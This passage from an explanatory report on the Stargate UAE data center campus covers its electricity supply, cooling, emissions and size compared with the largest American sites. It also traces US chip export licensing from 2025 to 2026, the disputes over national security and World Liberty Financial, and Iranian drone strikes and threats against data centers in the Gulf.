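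Engineers express the difference as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. A site with a PUE of 1.2 uses 20 percent more electricity than its computers do. IT Business Net assumes 1.18 for a modern data center in the UAE. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at peak for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. At Epoch AI's ratios, a campus with 5 gigawatts of IT power would need 6 to 7 gigawatts in total. If the first 200 megawatts had to cover the whole site rather than just the computers, they would support only 73,000 to 86,000 chips at the same ratios.

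Data centers also rarely run at full load. Epoch AI estimates that they use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. The table applies both adjustments and shows each share relative to the UAE's 2025 demand.

| Electricity in a year | 200 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers alone, at full load | 1.8 TWh (1%) | 8.8 TWh (5%) | 43.8 TWh (25%) |
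| With 18 percent more for cooling and losses | 2.1 TWh (1%) | 10.3 TWh (6%) | 51.7 TWh (30%) |
| The same, at 60 to 80 percent of full load | 1.2–1.7 TWh (1%) | 6.2–8.3 TWh (4–5%) | 31–41 TWh (18–24%) |

The full campus would therefore probably use a little less than a quarter of national demand, even if its 5 gigawatts exclude cooling. The first two buildings would make little difference to the national grid but a large difference within the data center industry. According to IT Business Net, all the data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, and Wood Mackenzie expected them to use just over 6 by 2030. The 1-gigawatt cluster could use as much as that 2030 total.

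Yearly totals also don't show whether the grid can supply enough power when demand peaks. In the PwC forecast that CSIS used, the UAE has 5.4 gigawatts to spare in 2030, just enough for a campus that needs 5 in total but too little for one that needs 6 or 7. The margin is wider if PwC's demand forecast already included some of the new data centers.

### Nuclear, solar and gas

Whatever the mix of nuclear, solar and gas, most of the campus's electricity will pass through Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), the state utility that buys and supplies all of Abu Dhabi's power. Electricity from different plants mixes on the grid, so claims that a particular plant supplies the campus mainly describe contracts and which plants Abu Dhabi builds to meet the new demand.

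The nuclear part is the Barakah plant, which reached its full capacity of 5.6 gigawatts in 2024, according to an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. Running without a break, it would generate 49 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the computers on a full campus would use. But Barakah was already supplying homes and businesses before the campus announcement, so other plants would have to replace any of its output that goes to data centers.

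Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, is building the solar part with EWEC and plans to start operations in 2027. The project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of battery storage to deliver up to 1 gigawatt day and night (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *UAE President witnesses launch of world's first 24/7 Solar PV, Battery Storage*, 2025).

The panels need about five times the capacity of the plant's output because they generate power for only part of the day. Supplying 1 gigawatt for 24 hours takes 24 gigawatt-hours, which 5.2 gigawatts of panels can produce in the equivalent of 4.6 hours at full power, or slightly more to cover battery losses. At midday, the plant sends 1 gigawatt to the grid and stores the rest. After sunset, the full batteries can supply 1 gigawatt for up to 19 hours, enough for a long winter night. Several consecutive days of dust or cloud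 would still drain them.

Gas would cover such periods. MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) cites an industry source saying that a gas plant in the Al Dhafra region was designed as backup for the solar project. The Abu Dhabi utility TAQA owns the 1-gigawatt plant and signed a contract in April 2025 to sell its power to EWEC for 24 years. By the end of that year, TAQA had arranged about $980 million in financing. MEES, an energy newsletter, reported that the plant was due to start in 2027. TAQA and EWEC said it would supply data center projects, according to Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing*.

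Al Dhafra is an open-cycle plant, in which gas turbines drive generators and release their hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for another turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas. Open-cycle plants are cheaper and quicker to build, and they start fast, which suits a backup, but they waste gas if they supply a data center all day. Yet EWEC spoke of "flexible baseload power" from Al Dhafra, which suggests it may run more often than a pure backup would.

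The solar project and the gas plant have a combined capacity of 2 gigawatts. But if the gas plant is meant to back up the solar project, together they can reliably supply only about 1 gigawatt. That would barely cover Stargate UAE if its 1 gigawatt includes cooling, and Stargate UAE may not get all of it. PV Tech's *Masdar hits financial close* reported in 2026 that data centers were the likely customers, but nobody had announced a formal supply agreement.

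Supplying all 5 gigawatts from solar power would take five projects like Masdar's, with 26 gigawatts of panels and 95 gigawatt-hours of batteries in total. Masdar's project costs $6.1 billion, so five would cost about $30 billion. Masdar and EWEC have agreed on a framework for 30 gigawatts of new solar capacity and 8 gigawatts of batteries across the UAE, according to PV Tech. Those panels would be enough for the campus, but they would also have to supply the rest of the country.

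Abu Dhabi is also adding larger gas plants. In November 2026, TAQA, EWEC and their partners completed the $2.1 billion financing of Taweelah C, a 2.6-gigawatt plant, according to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026). MEED's *Consortium signs PPA for Taweelah C power plant* (2026) reports that the combined-cycle plant will begin commercial operations in 2029. It would add to the general supply that the campus draws from.

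The remaining 4 gigawatts of the campus had no announced tenants in October 2025. At a technology conference in Dubai that month, a G42 official said the company was in "deep discussions" with other American cloud companies, Maccioni reported for Reuters. Abu Dhabi has little reason to build power plants for these companies before they sign.

### Cooling in the desert

Summer temperatures in the UAE average nearly 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38 degrees Celsius). The hotter the outside air, the more power a cooling system's compressors and fans need to move heat from the computers into it. This extra demand peaks on the same afternoons when air conditioners are running across Abu Dhabi. A data center with a yearly average PUE of 1.18 can therefore have a higher PUE in August, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

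A GB300 rack uses 140 kilowatts, eight times as much as a rack can draw at AUH6, the Abu Dhabi data center that opened in 2024. Cold air can't remove that much heat, so liquid has to carry it away from the chips. Khazna has adopted liquid cooling at a 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman, according to BriefGlance's *Khazna's 100MW Liquid-Cooled AI Data Hub Sets New Standard in the UAE*. Epoch AI considers that site similar to the buildings in Abu Dhabi.

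Liquid cooling doesn't have to use much water, because the same liquid can circulate in a closed loop. Water use depends on how the heat leaves the site. Dry coolers blow outside air over the pipes and use almost no water, but they need more electricity in hot weather. Evaporative cooling towers save electricity by evaporating some of the water, which then has to be replaced.

Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so cooling the first 200 megawatts of computers entirely by evaporation would take roughly 7 million liters a day, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. Cooling towers need somewhat more, because operators regularly drain some water to stop salt from building up. Five gigawatts would take about 180 million liters a day. Dry coolers would use almost no water at either size.

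Abu Dhabi gets much of its fresh water by removing salt from seawater. Modern plants that force seawater through membranes use 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 liters. At that rate, producing 7 million liters a day takes only about 1 megawatt, so evaporative cooling could save far more electricity than desalination would use. The harder problem is having enough desalination plants. Abu Dhabi also wants "nearly emissions-free water production by 2030", according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), and a large new user of water would make that goal more difficult to meet.

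The cooling plan may still change. Reuters reported that backup power and cooling systems were among the likely additions to the campus after Iran's attacks on the UAE.

### Emissions

The US Department of Commerce said that the mix of nuclear, solar and gas would "minimize carbon emissions". How much the mix limits emissions depends on which plants generate the additional electricity.

A combined-cycle gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and an open-cycle plant roughly 0.55. If combined-cycle plants supplied all the electricity, running at full load would cause emissions of about 0.7 million tonnes a year for the first 200 megawatts, 3.5 million for the 1-gigawatt cluster and 17.5 million for the 5-gigawatt campus, excluding power for cooling. EWEC must meet a target of 60 percent clean electricity by 2035, according to Zawya. If combined-cycle gas supplied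 the other 40 percent, the full campus would cause about 7 million tonnes a year.

The first buildings will probably start at the gas-heavy end of this range. Khazna finished them in 2026, but the solar project and the Al Dhafra plant are due in 2027. Until then, the computers will most likely run on the existing grid. MEED's *Unlocking AI's carbon conundrum* notes that gas plants dominate that grid.

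Power Line's *Masdar and EWEC commences construction of a solar-plus-storage project in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reports that the solar project is expected to save 5.7 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. If the plant delivers a constant gigawatt, that is 0.65 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which is more than gas plants normally emit, so the estimate looks high. The figure also depends on the solar power replacing dirtier power. If all of it goes to new data centers, Abu Dhabi's existing gas plants will keep running as before, and the project will prevent an increase in emissions without reducing them.

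How long the campus would need gas is disputed. The article on MEXC argues that data centers will prolong the UAE's dependence on fossil fuels through 2035, because they need power 99.999 percent of the time, or all but about five minutes a year, and solar panels and batteries cannot yet guarantee that. The argument is weaker for sudden failures, because even a fast gas turbine takes minutes to start, and data centers normally cover the first moments with their own batteries and then use diesel generators. It is stronger when cloud or dust lasts for days, because gas is then harder to replace.

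### The largest American sites

The first 200 megawatts are small by the standards of late 2026. The largest AI data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November. Amazon owns it, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses it. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, was second. OpenAI's site in Abilene was third, with about four times the power of the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi.

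The table combines Epoch AI's figures for the four largest American sites with its projections for Stargate UAE.

| Site | IT power, in megawatts | Computing, in H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
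| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts (projected) | 200 | 253,000 | 1,270 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt (projected for 2028) | 1,000 | 2,021,000 | 2,020 |

New Carlisle has the most power but ranks third in computing, because Amazon fills its data centers with chips it designed itself, which do less work per watt by this measure. Power alone is therefore a poor guide to how Stargate UAE will compare with its rivals. With the chips Epoch AI expects, the full cluster would have slightly less power than New Carlisle has now but about two and a half times its computing.

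Epoch AI expects the American sites to grow as well by 2028, reaching 2,263 megawatts at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, 1,925 at New Carlisle and 1,750 at a Stargate site in New Mexico. It found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued until January 2028, the largest site would have about 4 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as Stargate UAE.

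The two governments presented the campus as the largest outside the United States, but the finished part is not yet the largest. DayOne's data center in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, already has 473 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI.

At 5 gigawatts, the campus would have more than twice the planned power of Fairwater Wisconsin and a third of the 15.1 gigawatts of IT power at all 96 data centers that Epoch AI covered in late 2026. But Epoch AI counts planned capacity only at sites where construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, and it lists only 1 gigawatt for Abu Dhabi.

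## US permission to export the chips, May 2025 to July 2026

When the companies announced Stargate UAE, Nvidia could not ship its best chips to Abu Dhabi without a license from the US Commerce Department. In the autumn of 2025, the department issued the Trump administration's first licenses for the UAE to American companies. In November it let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 chips. On 10 July 2026 it stopped requiring licenses for chips going to G42, OpenAI, Oracle and several other named recipients in the UAE. G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department extends it.

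### The Biden-era rule

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and extended the restrictions to the UAE and other countries a year later, because officials feared that China would get the chips through intermediaries. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world and capped the amount that many countries, including the UAE, could import. Companies could exceed the national caps if they accepted security commitments. Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, the day the two presidents unveiled the campus.

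The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It objected that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule.

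The bureau announced that it would publish a regulation rescinding the rule. More than a year later, it had neither repealed nor replaced the rule, according to the law firm Covington's client note *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) prematurely described the rule as rescinded.

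Dropping the rule removed the cap on the UAE but not the 2023 license requirement. After May 2025, the number of chips that could go to Abu Dhabi depended on how many the department chose to license.

### The reported allowance of 500,000 chips a year

Unnamed sources gave the first figures during Trump's trip to the Gulf. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025), published by Bloomberg on 13 May, reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the country. Two days later, a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025) gave the same figures and added that the arrangement might last until 2030. Both stressed that the terms could still change.

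American officials had at one point planned to approve only about 100,000 chips a year for the whole UAE, according to a later Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). The final plan gave G42 alone that many.

Accounts differ on whether the number was a guarantee or a ceiling. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, called it a guaranteed quota in *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Bloomberg reported that the United States planned to approve "up to" 500,000 chips.

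A limit on the number of chips also loosens over time, since each generation is more powerful than the last. The draft left the definition of an advanced chip to a working group that did not yet exist. One source told Reuters the term could mean Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300, or its more powerful successor, Rubin. Hawkins and colleagues' sources expected G42's share to reach the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times what the Biden-era rule would have allowed. If a GB300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, that is 400,000 to 600,000 GB300s, or four to six years of G42's annual share.

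The first 200 megawatts would probably hold about 100,000 chips, as The Times of Israel (2025) reported. G42's share of 100,000 chips a year would therefore fill 200 megawatts a year, or 1 gigawatt in five years. If deliveries had begun in January 2026, they would have filled the gigawatt around the start of 2031. If the arrangement stopped in 2027 after three full years, G42 would have received only enough chips for about 600 megawatts.

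American companies could fill a gigawatt in about 15 months if they imported their full share of 400,000 chips a year and sent them all to Stargate UAE. The whole allowance of 500,000 chips would fill about a gigawatt a year, and the 5-gigawatt campus in about five years. Later chips that use more power each would shorten these times, because fewer would be needed to fill each gigawatt.

### Licenses in return for investment

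Nearly five months after the May agreement, the chip deal had stalled. investingLive's *Nvidia's U.A.E. chip deal stalls* (2025) summarized a Wall Street Journal report on the reasons. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had tied the licenses to Emirati investments in the United States, which the UAE had not finalized. Worries about China added to the delay. The delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Sacks, the White House adviser who had promoted the deal.

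Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report* described a deal in which the Emirates would invest up to a billion dollars in exchange for approval to buy a billion dollars' worth of chips. Bloomberg also reported that the UAE would match the chip shipments dollar for dollar. In May, the White House had instead described a match based on capacity, and OpenAI had described one based on what G42 and its partners spent in the Emirates. Reuters had reported that G42 had to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE.

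American companies were due to buy four-fifths of the chips, so matching the value of all of them could cost the UAE much more than matching only its own spending. It isn't certain that the American purchases counted toward the amount the UAE had to match. But a US official told Bloomberg that the first licenses, all for American companies, came after the UAE had made concrete plans for a reciprocal amount of investment, which suggests that those purchases counted.

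Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt, which is about $50,000 per GB300 chip. At that price, matching 500,000 chips would take about $25 billion a year. The UAE had promised easily enough, at $1.4 trillion over ten years, or an average of $140 billion a year. But it had not divided the pledge into specific projects, and Lutnick wanted commitments he could check before he granted the licenses.

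### The first licenses, September to November 2025

Microsoft was the first company to obtain licenses for the UAE under Trump. The department approved them in September 2025, and Microsoft announced them on 3 November as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment in the country. They allowed it to ship Nvidia GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s, a model from 2020. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100 on Nvidia's published 8-bit speeds, so the licenses covered only about 7,500 chips, enough to use 15 megawatts. Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under earlier licenses.

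The announcement seemed to contradict President Trump, who had said the most advanced chips would not leave the United States (Associated Press, *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE*, 2025).

Bloomberg had reported in October that the department had recently approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies with facilities in the UAE. G42 received none. Bloomberg's sources named Oracle, the future co-operator of Stargate UAE, but not the other customers, so Microsoft's licenses may have been among those approved. At $50,000 per chip, each billion dollars would buy 20,000 chips, enough to fill 40 megawatts of data center capacity. The licenses could have covered much of the first 200 megawatts, but Bloomberg did not report which data centers the chips were for.

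G42 received approval to buy the chips on 19 November 2025, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said that G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. G42's allowance was about a third of the annual share reported in May and would fill about 70 megawatts of data center capacity.

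The approval also changed who could hold the chips. A few weeks after Trump's Gulf trip, Lutnick had told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data center and the cloud service connected to it. The department was now licensing an Emirati company, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Edge Singapore reported that people familiar with the matter declined to give Bloomberg details of those requirements but said the wider agreements with both countries included terms against passing technology to foreign adversaries.

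The first shipments of Nvidia processors arrived about six months later, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Microsoft was already using Nvidia chips in the country, so "first" presumably refers to chips sent under the 2025 partnership.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

Until July 2026, the Commerce Department decided on each license separately. It then replaced most of those decisions with a list of approved recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of 10 July, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), presents the change as recognition of the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including its support in the war with Iran that had begun that February. The change took effect on 10 July, and the full text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), appeared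 in the Federal Register on 14 July.

American export rules sort countries into groups, which help determine the goods a country can receive without an individual license. The UAE had been in D:3, for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missiles. The bureau removed it from both and placed it in A:5, the group with the most generous license exceptions. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that the UAE is the only A:5 member outside the international agreements through which governments coordinate export controls. The other members include NATO countries and other close allies, but not Israel or Saudi Arabia.

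After the move to A:5, the bureau still required a license for AI chips going to the UAE, exempting only shipments whose final recipient and end users are all on a new list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that the list matters more than the change of group because a company that isn't on it gains nothing from the change.

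The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which has not been repealed, added a worldwide license requirement to the regulations. The bureau relies on that requirement for the most powerful chips, according to Covington. It enforces the requirement for unlisted recipients in the UAE but does not enforce it for many other countries. For a less powerful category of chips, the bureau had to add the UAE to the regulations by name.

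The table shows how the rule treats each recipient. Its third column covers Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets approved recipients obtain certain military goods, satellites and industrial equipment without individual licenses.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | Eligible | None |
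| G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42 | No license needed | Not eligible | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed | Eligible | None |
| MGX | License needed, but the bureau intends to review applications favorably | Not eligible | Does not apply |
| Other companies | License needed unless the bureau adds them to the list | Eligible only if the bureau adds them | Does not apply |

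The list includes Oracle and OpenAI (under its legal name, OpenAI Group PBC) but not Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds the data centers. The entries for American companies cover all their subsidiaries, but G42's entry mentions only G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry. Khazna's absence may not matter if it provides only the buildings and G42, Oracle or OpenAI receives the chips. The exemption for the Emirati government does not cover state-owned companies or contractors.

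STA has a minor role in data center construction. The bureau expects the American companies to use it for security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras. G42, which is building Stargate UAE, can't use it.

Companies can apply to the bureau to join the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

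The new rule sets no yearly limit on chips for the companies it exempts. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that G42 could buy chips freely for at least nine months and that limits on American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI would also end. While the exemption lasts, G42 is not held to 100,000 chips a year, a pace at which filling a gigawatt would take five years. G42 would still need the money, and Nvidia would need enough chips to sell.

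The nine-month approval lasts 270 days, until 6 April 2027. The bureau wrote that if G42 and Core42 had not become US companies by then, they would have to apply to stay on the list. Squire Patton Boggs noted that the bureau did not define "US company". The term could mean a company that is registered in the United States, has its headquarters there or is majority-owned by American investors. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. Even if it does, the approval might still lapse, because a note to the list ends it automatically on 6 April unless the bureau publishes a notice.

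The deadline gives the partners a reason to have American companies buy the chips. If G42 lost its place on the list, new shipments to G42 would need licenses again, but shipments to OpenAI and Oracle would not. Epoch AI names G42 as the likely owner of the chips in Stargate UAE.

Several conditions apply to everyone on the list. Exporters still need a license to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. The department had restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Mondaq. Exporters may also need a license if they know that a buyer will train AI models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Because the bureau created the list by regulation, it can change the list at any time.

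The bureau also wrote in its press release that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to match its AI investments in the United States, but it did not make the exemption depend on a particular sum or project. In 2025, Lutnick could withhold a license until he saw an investment plan. After July 2026, his main way to pressure G42 was the April deadline, and to pressure the American companies he would have to change the rule.

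### The national security dispute

Some of the opposition came from Trump's own party and administration. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, called in May 2025 for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" before any agreement went ahead. Administration officials told Bloomberg that the United States had got too little in return for raising the allowance from 100,000 chips to 500,000, and that the security conditions in the May framework were not detailed enough.

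The critics' most basic fear was that chips sent to the UAE would end up in China. Sacks replied that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of them. The bureau also has an export control officer in the UAE and credits the country with enforcing its own controls. Diversion is also harder because a GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne and inspectors can count the racks in a building. The best evidence for the critics is G42's record, above all the report that its technology had reached Huawei by 2022. But that was before G42 cut ties with Chinese suppliers, and the report did not concern Nvidia chips.

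Counting racks would not show who was using them, because a Chinese company could rent computing time in Abu Dhabi over the internet. Critics of the July 2026 rule feared this, according to Mattone (2026), *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. Lutnick's answer in 2025 was that an approved American company would run the cloud service and so control who used it. That answer covers chips that Microsoft or Oracle operates, but not those that G42 or the Emirati government can now receive directly.

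It is unclear whether the published rules restrict Chinese cloud customers. The bureau's guidance on training models applies only when the supplier has reason to know that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It does not clearly cover training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company. The July 2026 rule requires every end user to be on the list but does not specify whether a cloud customer counts as an end user. The unpublished terms of the US-UAE framework or of G42's approval may be stricter.

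Critics also worry about the security of the data centers. To answer requests in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to keep copies of its models there, and a thief who copied the files could run the models elsewhere. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that although the UAE had been a great partner against Iran, it had not necessarily "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". In 2024, the House committee on China gave a similar warning about OpenAI's dealings with G42.

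The partners reply that American companies will operate the cluster and control access to it, using security tools from Cisco. Microsoft's experience gives this some support, since the department approved its licenses only after the company had accepted stringent safeguards. But those safeguards cover sites that Microsoft runs, so they are weaker evidence of what G42 can do on its own.

Other officials objected to building such a large site outside the United States. Computers abroad depend on another country's laws, power supply and safety, and Iran's attacks on the UAE in 2026 gave this objection more weight. The promise of matching investment was partly a response to the objection, because American capacity was supposed to grow alongside Emirati capacity. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States needs more total computing power than China and should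 build with partners abroad to get it. OpenAI's dependence on the UAE is small for now, because its Texas site alone is far larger than the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. The dependence would grow if G42 built the whole campus and OpenAI used a large part of it.

Sacks mainly argued that refusing to sell the chips would help China more than selling them would. He told reporters in October 2025 that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", while Biden's had forced countries there to turn to China. Soliman (2026) similarly argued in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that clear American security standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

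Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering customers in the UAE a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, a generation-old model, and remote access to better systems in China, but had attracted little interest. Sacks took the offer as a reason to move faster, while other Trump officials concluded that Huawei could not supply many chips. A few thousand older chips could not have replaced the 500,000 the UAE was seeking each year, so the United States probably had time to negotiate stricter terms. However, Huawei's capacity could grow, and a country that builds its data centers around one company's chips and software will find it expensive to switch.

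Outsiders can't judge the safeguards properly while the conditions remain secret. The Middle East Institute, which favors the exports, urged the department to publish G42's security and reporting requirements so that other countries would know what they had to meet.

The July 2026 rule ended much of the argument inside the government because, without license applications to approve, skeptical officials have no regular occasion to object. Officials had disputed G42's licenses partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce Department official told Reuters that there would no longer be room for such debate. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). An Emirati minister, Saeed Al Hajeri, said the decision recognized his country's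 system for enforcing export controls (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*).

### The dispute over World Liberty Financial

Democrats in Congress have raised a different objection, that the Emirati officials seeking the chips were also doing business with the president's family. Emirati money went by two routes to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture in which Trump and his family have a stake.

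One was a stablecoin called USD1, which World Liberty issues. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to stay at a fixed value, usually one dollar. MGX, the fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A stablecoin's issuer usually holds the dollars customers pay for it and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use.

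The other was a direct purchase. A January 2026 press report alleged that four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, lieutenants of an Abu Dhabi royal had secretly agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. The buyers were to pay half up front, with $187 million going to Trump family entities. The Drudge Retort user C0RI0LANUS (2026) quoted these details in *Senate Democrats Demand Hearing on Trump's UAE Crypto Deal*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, identified the buyer as the royal behind G42 and MGX, who is Sheikh Tahnoon. She also said Trump's financial disclosure showed a $263 million windfall related to the deal.

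In June 2026, Senate Democrats alleged that the UAE had received a series of favorable decisions after investing in the family's business (IANS, *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy*, 2026). When the export rule appeared in July, Warren called it "corrupt" and demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify to Congress about it. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said it looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme".

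The White House denied any conflict of interest, and the Commerce Department cited the UAE's military partnership and its commitment to protecting American technology to justify the rule. Trump defended keeping his stake in World Liberty that November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026). Later that month, IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported renewed scrutiny of the investment and the chip approvals that followed it.

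The order of events fits the accusation but does not prove it. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty deals had influenced the department. The administration also had other reasons to favor the UAE, including the promised $1.4 trillion and the country's help against Iran. Lutnick's department had held up the chip licenses in 2025 until it saw investment plans, which is hard to explain if the payments had bought the approvals. But officials can have a conflict of interest without a proven exchange of favors, and the bureau promised MGX favorable treatment in a single sentence of the rule without giving a reason for singling it out.

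## The Iran war and the revised plan for the campus, February to September 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, including the UAE, and within days drones had damaged three Amazon data centers in the region. In April the Iranian military threatened Stargate UAE by name. By then Emirati officials had begun to reconsider the design of the whole campus. Reuters reported in September that the first phase would probably go ahead as planned, with added protection, and that the rest would be spread over several sites.

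### Drones hit Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disclosed the damage late on 2 March. Fortune (2026) reported that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the UAE, and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some places water used to fight fires caused more damage. The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the UAE attack was the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data center.

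The near miss in Bahrain matters for the design of any data center in the region. A drone can shut down a data center without hitting the computers, because they stop when they lose power or cooling and much of the equipment for both is outside the building.

From the start, AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain operations again later that month. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that in April the disruption spread to a second group of data centers there and took all of AWS's Bahrain services offline. In the UAE, some customers' software kept running, but AWS said it could not support that software reliably and urged them to move elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reported during a truce that repairs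 would take months even if the fighting stopped.

### The April threat to Stargate UAE

Around the end of March, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. The list included G42, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), although The Next Web (2026) described all 18 companies as American. Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco were also on the list, so it covered at least four of the six companies behind Stargate UAE.

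On 3 April an IRGC officer, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video threatening the cluster. It showed a satellite view of apparently empty desert, then night-vision footage of the site, with a caption claiming that Google had hidden it. A satellite photograph taken before construction began in 2025 would also have shown empty desert.

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* that the IRGC said it would destroy the data center if the United States bombed Iranian power plants and desalination plants, as President Trump's government had threatened to do. Abdullahi, like reporters at several other outlets, called the site OpenAI's, although G42 was building it. OpenAI's name probably made the site a more valuable target for Iran than an Emirati data center with the same equipment would have been.

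Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran attacked it during the war. The buildings would therefore be at some risk even if Iran did not target them, because a missile that missed the base or debris from an interception could hit them.

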